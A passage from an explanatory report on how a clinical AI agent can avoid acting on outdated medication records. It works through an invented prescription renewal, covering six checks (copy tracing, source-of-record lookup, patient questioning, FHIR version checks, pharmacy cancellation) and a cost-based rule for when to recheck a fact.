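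Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, propose leaving unknown start and end dates open instead of inserting placeholders. They also store the date of an event as a period no narrower than the source supports, so an event "in March" would cover the whole month. An open end date means that a fact is still true as far as the system's records show. On 20 April, the open end date on Mrs Hale's new dose would therefore mean only that nobody had reported a change. The researchers have specified the part of their system that would reason about these dates, but have not built it yet.

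### Marks that the search ignores

Even accurate dates and marks have no effect if the search doesn't use them, as Murshed found with Graphiti's default search. A developer who looked only at the database would have seen the marks and assumed they worked.

To test a store, a developer could save a dose of 250 micrograms, replace it with 125, ask for the current dose and read what the software passes to the model. That text should not include the old dose, since models don't always use dates well when given both values. If the developer then asks what the dose was in February, before the change, the software should return the old one.

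## Checks before acting, worked through on a prescription renewal

Even an agent with well-kept records has to check that they are still true before it acts. Suppose Mr Doyle, another invented patient, takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. On 9 January his doctor prescribes 20 milligrams a day and records the dose in a note. Seven later notes copy that line, the last on 2 June. In May he faints, and a hospital finds his blood pressure is too low. On 14 May the hospital lowers the dose to 10 milligrams in the order system it shares with the clinic, and gives him 30 tablets. Nobody tells his pharmacy, which still holds the January prescription with refills left. On 20 June he asks the clinic for more tablets, and its AI agent starts the renewal.

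In Mr Doyle's record, eight notes list 20 milligrams and one order lists 10. As with Mrs Hale's digoxin, the dose is wrong both in most of the entries and in the newest one. The six checks below would keep an agent from renewing the wrong dose. All six find something in Mr Doyle's case, which would be rare in a real renewal.

### Counting eight notes as one

The agent first traces the dose in each note back to the person who originally recorded it. All eight notes trace back to an entry from 9 January, so they count as a single observation, four months older than the hospital's order.

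Tracing requires a record of who copied what. Tsou and colleagues recommend that EHRs mark copied text and make its source, author and date easy to find. Epic's log partly does this, but Grattan and colleagues warn that it may credit an intermediate author instead of the original one. The note of 2 June might therefore lead only to the note before it, and the agent would have to go back note by note until it reached January.

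Without a log, software has to infer copying from the wording. In *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings*, Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues (2017) trained a program on 400 hospital notes to pick out new information and tested it on 191 more. The version that best found new statements caught 87% of them, but only 62% of the statements it flagged were new. In a record with 100 new statements, it would miss 13 and wrongly flag about 53 old ones. The misses are more dangerous because one could be a changed dose. People find the task hard too. The four medical students who marked up the notes agreed only 68% of the time.

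Counting all copies of an entry as one piece of evidence can also discard a real confirmation. If a doctor asked Mr Doyle about his dose in March and left the copied line alone because it was right, the line reflects a new observation, but the log records it only as a copy.

Several organisations told Tsou and colleagues' working group that their systems slowed down significantly after they began marking copied text. Coloured text or pop-up labels can also clutter a note for human readers until they switch them off. An agent doesn't need colours and could read the sources from a separate log, which is one of the options the group suggests.

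There is little evidence that marking prevents harm. Some clinicians interviewed by Corby and colleagues wanted software to identify copied text automatically and display its author, but this shows only that there is demand for the feature. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting new text saved readers time. For software that reads notes, *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026) recommends giving heavily duplicated notes less weight or declining to draw a conclusion from them, and reporting how often the software declines.

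### Whether hospitals can prevent the copies

The agent would have less tracing to do if doctors copied less. In July 2016, Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei began limiting copying with software that blocked doctors from saving a progress note more than 70% similar to earlier ones. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) tracked the results until the end of 2018 in *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records*.

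| Period | Copying | Patients readmitted for the same disease within 14 days | Discharge summaries finished within 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the ban | 35.7% | 3.46% | 93.7% |
| First 11 months | 26.6% | 2.68% | 90.6% |
| Summer 2017 | 22.8% | 0.86% | 91.8% |
| Autumn 2017 to end of 2018 | 21.8% | 0.81% | 92.6% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the restriction may have improved care, but the timing raises doubts. Readmissions fell most between the first 11 months and the summer of 2017, while average copying fell by only four percentage points. During that summer, copying was rising by nearly three points a month. The hospital was also moving more of its records onto computers in those years, and the study had no comparison hospital. Deaths and length of stay did not change.

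Such a ban might not have stopped the error in Mr Doyle's notes, because a new note with one pasted line about lisinopril is well below 70%. Corby and colleagues think removing the copying tools is unworkable, because so many clinicians rely on them and copying is built into the computer's operating system.

Redesigned templates have had more consistent effects on length than on copying. For *A Prescription for Note Bloat* (2018), Kahn, Stewart and colleagues gave first-year residents at four American teaching hospitals a lecture and a new template that inserted less text automatically and prompted them to type the relevant results. The researchers compared 200 notes from before the change with 199 from after. Notes became about 25% shorter, and residents signed them more than an hour earlier in the day. Scores for accuracy and for being up to date both rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5.

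The reviewers knew which notes came from which period, and they often disagreed about the notes' quality. The residents also had several more months of experience by the second period. The share of notes copied from another doctor fell from 14% to 5%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Fish and Nguyen report in *Less Is More* that copied-forward text fell only from 49% to 45% after a later redesign at Mount Sinai in New York, which also came with teaching. Repeated feedback may help more than a single lecture. *Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* describes a newborn intensive care unit where compliance with seven documentation requirements rose from 35% to 81% after it combined a template with regular audits. Compliance measures whether doctors recorded what they should, though, and a complete note can still contain an old dose.

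New York University's hospitals changed what their note templates contain. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (Feldman, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes notes with links that open the patient's current data in a panel beside the text. The doctor looks at the data and types only what matters. Notes written with the new templates were about a third to nearly a half shorter than earlier notes. The researchers did not measure whether the new notes were more accurate.

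An agent's memory could work similarly. It could save the order's identifier and an instruction to look up the dose, instead of saving "lisinopril 20 milligrams". It would then have no saved dose to go stale, but it would depend on the order system being available.

### Reading the order itself

The agent next reads the lisinopril order in the shared system, which is the source of record for the prescribed dose. It finds 10 milligrams, ordered on 14 May and still active. By comparing against this order, the agent can recognize the old dose in the notes and any old dose in its own memory.

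Tracing the copies was still worthwhile. The note of 2 June is later than the hospital's order, so the clinic's doctor might have decided to go back to 20 milligrams and forgotten to change the order. That is unlikely because the dose in the note was copied forward from January. If the agent found no earlier source for the dose, it should ask the note's author.

The lookup takes one tool call and requires permission to use the order system. The clinic's software should also display the current order on the renewal screen, whether or not the agent looks it up, because the agent in Kadu and colleagues' booking test did far better when the screen showed the current location.

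The agent should read the whole order. HL7's specification for exchanging FHIR data lets software request selected fields, but warns that a partial record might not be suitable for other uses. An agent that requested only the dose, to save space in its context, might not see that someone had stopped the drug.

Reading the source of record can't expose an error in the source itself. In the AHRQ PSNet case, the caesarean section was on the man's problem list, where a doctor would expect to find the correct history. The error was found only because he asked for a copy of his records before moving to another state, and a doctor new to the practice read them.

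### Looking for events since the order

An order can be current even though the reason for it has changed. The agent therefore searches for anything after 14 May that bears on lisinopril, such as a kidney test, a new drug, an allergy, a hospital stay or a message about dizziness. It finds a blood test from 10 June that shows a high potassium level. Lisinopril can raise potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heartbeat. The agent should not decide how to respond, so it sends the result to the doctor, who orders a repeat test.

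For drugs, the clinic can write much of the search list in advance, because the label names the tests and conditions that matter. When the connections are specific to one case, the software needs saved links, as Tether does. Both designs miss events that nobody recorded, or that another organisation recorded in a system the agent can't reach. If a private laboratory had done Mr Doyle's blood test, the agent might have found no result and taken that as a sign that nothing was wrong.

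This check takes more work than reading the order, because a doctor has to judge its findings. The evidence for it is moderate. Doctors changed or stopped more drugs after the kidney alerts that Sonoda describes were introduced, but in nearly half the cases they still made no change within a day. In some of those cases, the doctor may have had good reason to wait.

### Asking the patient

The agent sends Mr Doyle a message asking which lisinopril tablets he takes and how many a day. He replies that he finished the hospital's tablets on 12 June and went back to an old bottle of 20 mg tablets. No computer system had a record of this. The doctor needs to know it to interpret his blood pressure and the repeat blood test, and the clinic has to tell him to stop using the old tablets.

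Someone who doesn't remember the dose may say yes when asked, "Are you still taking 20 milligrams?" An open question, perhaps with a request for a photograph of the label, gives the agent something it can compare with the order.

Patients find errors that clinicians have missed. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 22,889 patients at three American health systems who had read their doctors' notes. About 21% had found at least one mistake, and 42% of those patients considered the worst one serious. Among 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes, 50 concerned medications or allergies. One patient had spotted an infusion dose that was wrong by a factor of ten.

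Some of these errors were stale facts. For example, one patient had recovered from drug use, but the notes still described them as an active user. Other errors had never been true of the patient, such as notes about someone else.

These figures can't show how many notes contain errors, because only 22% of invited patients responded and the researchers did not check the reported mistakes against the records. In a smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, 26 of 210 patients (12.4%) identified errors. Patients also differ in what they notice or report. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 26% of people with a master's degree or doctorate reported a mistake, compared with 12% of those with no education beyond high school. A group that reports fewer mistakes may not have better records.

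Reading notes can also help a patient stop an error in progress. In focus groups reported in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), one patient described a call from a pharmacist who was about to supply the wrong drug. The patient read out the correct one from the doctor's note. But another participant said correcting mistakes in the notes took a lot of time and energy, and thought everyone had assumed that the previous person had checked them. The resulting guidelines tell clinicians to verify a patient's history before recording it.

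Medication reconciliation involves asking the patient this question and comparing the drug lists. It works best when the patient's answer doesn't come from those lists. Two reconciliations missed the Veterans Affairs patient's prednisone because both relied on the same incomplete data.

Asking takes some effort from the patient and may delay the renewal by a day or two. The agent also can't learn from the patient what the doctor intends. Mr Doyle is right that he takes 20 milligrams, but the clinic should not renew that dose.

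### Checking the version when writing

The repeat test comes back normal, and at 9:00 on 23 June the doctor approves a renewal at 10 milligrams. At 10:00 a hospital doctor who is seeing Mr Doyle about his fainting lowers the order to 5 milligrams. At 11:00 the agent, which read the order three days earlier, submits the renewal.

A version check can stop it. FHIR servers that keep versions give each record a version number and send it along with the record.

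1. On 20 June the agent reads the order and saves its version number, 3.
2. The hospital's change creates version 4.
3. The agent submits its update with the condition that the order must still be at version 3.
4. The server compares the numbers, finds that they differ and refuses the update.
5. The agent reads the order again, finds 5 milligrams and goes back to the doctor.

Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* documents this procedure for the company's health-data service. The condition goes into a field called If-Match, and the server returns error 412 if the versions don't match. The agent can also use the version number to recheck the order, requesting it only if it has changed. If it hasn't, the server returns a short "not modified" reply instead of the record.

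An agent has to learn what each server's error codes mean. The British health service's Spine, which connects record systems across England, uses different codes. According to the NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*, a mismatch produces error 409, and error 412 means that the request contained no version. The Spine rejects every update that lacks a version, so a programmer can't leave the check out by accident.

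Other servers may not offer the check. HL7 recommends full support for versions but doesn't require it, because many existing systems lack it and would be hard to rebuild. Each server has to declare whether it supports versions and whether it accepts updates that depend on them. The clinic can read that declaration before letting an agent write to the system.

If the software writes a renewal as a new order, the server has no earlier version to compare it with, and the agent would add an order for 10 milligrams beside the hospital's order for 5. The software can prevent this by closing the old order and creating the new one in a single transaction. The server then rejects both steps if the old order has changed.

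The doctor's approval needs a version number too, because the doctor approved a renewal based on version 3. CDS Hooks is a standard that lets software suggest changes to a clinician. In *Managing resource contention*, GitHub user dennispatterson (2018) pointed out that a suggestion could not include the version of the record it was based on. A clinician could therefore accept a suggestion after someone else had changed the record.

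Coding agents face the same problem with files. According to the blogger finisky, in *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, Anthropic's coding agent compares the time a file last changed with the time the model last read it, and refuses an edit if the file has changed since that reading. One comparison happens before the user is asked for permission, so that nobody approves an edit based on an old version of the file. After a refusal, the agent has to read the file again, because repeating the same edit will keep failing.

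Version checks use almost no computing resources and are simple enough that they hardly need a trial. But each one detects changes only in the record it is run on. If a new potassium result had arrived at 10:00 instead of a new dose, the order would still have been at version 3 and the server would have accepted the renewal. The agent should therefore repeat its search for later events just before it writes.

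### Removing the old prescription

The doctor approves 5 milligrams, and this time the server accepts the order. The pharmacy still has the January prescription for 20 milligrams, so the clinic sends a cancellation with that order's identifier. The agent should keep the task open until the pharmacy acknowledges the cancellation. The results of CancelRx at UW Health strongly support this step.

If the pharmacy replies that it can't find the prescription, a member of staff has to phone. If no reply arrives, the agent should treat the old prescription as active. The cancellation doesn't remove the 20-milligram tablets in Mr Doyle's cupboard. He mentioned them only because the agent asked what he was taking.

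### When to look again

Running every check before every action would be wasteful, so an agent needs a rule for when a fact is old enough to check again. Ordinary reasoning about expected costs gives a simple one. Let r be the rate at which the fact changes, a the time since someone last confirmed it at its source, L the loss from acting on an outdated value, and c the cost of a check. If changes come at random and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one has occurred is 1 − exp(−ra). The agent should check again when

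(1 − exp(−ra)) × L > c

Suppose a dose changes on average once every 200 days, so r is 0.005 a day. Let the loss be 100 and the cost 1, in any unit that suits both. The agent should then check when the chance of a change exceeds 1%. Solving for a gives

a > −ln(1 − c/L) / r = −ln(0.99) / 0.005 ≈ 2 days

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for lisinopril, and a clinic would have to estimate its own. Karhade's shelf lives could help it estimate r, the rate of change, since a fact with a longer shelf life changes less often.

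When Mr Doyle asked for his renewal, the hospital's order was 37 days old. If nobody had confirmed it since, the chance that it had changed was about 17% and the expected loss was 17, far more than the loss from stopping to check. The eight notes don't change that calculation, because copying the order doesn't confirm it and shouldn't reset its age to zero.

The cost term explains why the agent should treat its checks differently. With the same rate and loss, the waiting times are:

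| Check | Illustrative cost | Look again after |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads the order | 0.01 | 29 minutes |
| Agent asks the patient | 1 | 2 days |
| Doctor reviews the case | 10 | 21 days |

Software can read the order before almost every action, whereas a doctor should review it at intervals or when another check finds something. If one outdated dose could do ten times as much harm, all three waiting times would shrink to about a tenth or less.

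The rule fails when changes come in bursts. A dose may stay the same for two years and then change three times in the two weeks after a hospital stay. During those two weeks the rate is about 0.2 changes a day, so the waiting time for a check that costs 1 falls from two days to a little over an hour. An agent using the long-term average would wait far too long when the patient is least stable. The clinic can also require a check, however recent the last one, after events such as a hospital admission, a new prescriber or an abnormal test.

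The rule also assumes that the check would reveal any change. If it finds only half of all changes, the agent should replace L with L/2, which doubles the waiting time to about four days. A check that reads another stale copy finds none. If the agent checked Mr Doyle's dose against the pharmacy's computer, it would get 20 milligrams and record today as the date of the last check. It would then be more confident in the wrong dose than if it had not checked. Before setting a waiting time, the clinic should make sure the check reaches the source and test it at the point of use with a fictitious patient.

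### Whether more checks would make things worse

Clinicians may object that they already get too many warnings and that six more checks would make the problem worse. Evidence from hospitals supports this objection. UW Health's pharmacists soon stopped looking closely at most electronic cancellations, and Veterans Affairs staff could hardly have kept up the manual checks their leaders asked for.

Each added check also adds false alarms. Suppose each of six checks wrongly flags 5% of sound renewals, independently of the others. About 74% of sound renewals (0.95⁶) would pass all six, so roughly one in four would be wrongly stopped. A doctor who saw that many false alarms would probably start approving flagged renewals without reading them.

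The objection is strongest against checks that make work for people. The agent can trace copies, read the order and compare versions in the background, and it needs to interrupt the doctor only when a result would change the renewal. In Mr Doyle's case, it would interrupt the doctor three times, about the potassium result, the tablets he was actually taking and the hospital's new dose. It would not need to warn the doctor that eight notes disagree with the order once it had traced those notes to January.

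When the agent does interrupt the doctor, it should state what it found. "The hospital lowered this dose to 5 milligrams at 10:00 today" lets the doctor decide at once, whereas "please verify the dose" makes the doctor repeat the search. The booking agent also rarely acted on a bare reminder.

Delay is harder to avoid. If the agent waits three days for a reply and Mr Doyle has no tablets, his blood pressure may rise. The cost c should include that risk, which will sometimes make it better to act before every answer has arrived. The doctor could approve a week's supply at the current dose while the clinic waits, with a date set for a nurse to phone him. If the drug were more dangerous, or the patient still had plenty of tablets, the clinic might reasonably wait for the answer.

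Waiting also gives the facts more time to change, as they did between the doctor's approval and the agent's update. The agent should therefore run the quick checks twice, once at the start, to catch obvious errors before anyone spends time on them, and again just before it updates the record.

The table gives the faults each check can catch. "Partly" means that success depends on what someone recorded or remembers.

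| Check | Old dose copied into new notes | Newer order replaces the dose | Reason for the dose has changed | Patient takes a different dose | Order changes during the task | Pharmacy keeps the old prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace copies and count them once | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Read the source of record | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Look for later events | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
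| Ask the patient | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Compare versions when writing | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cancel and await acknowledgement | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
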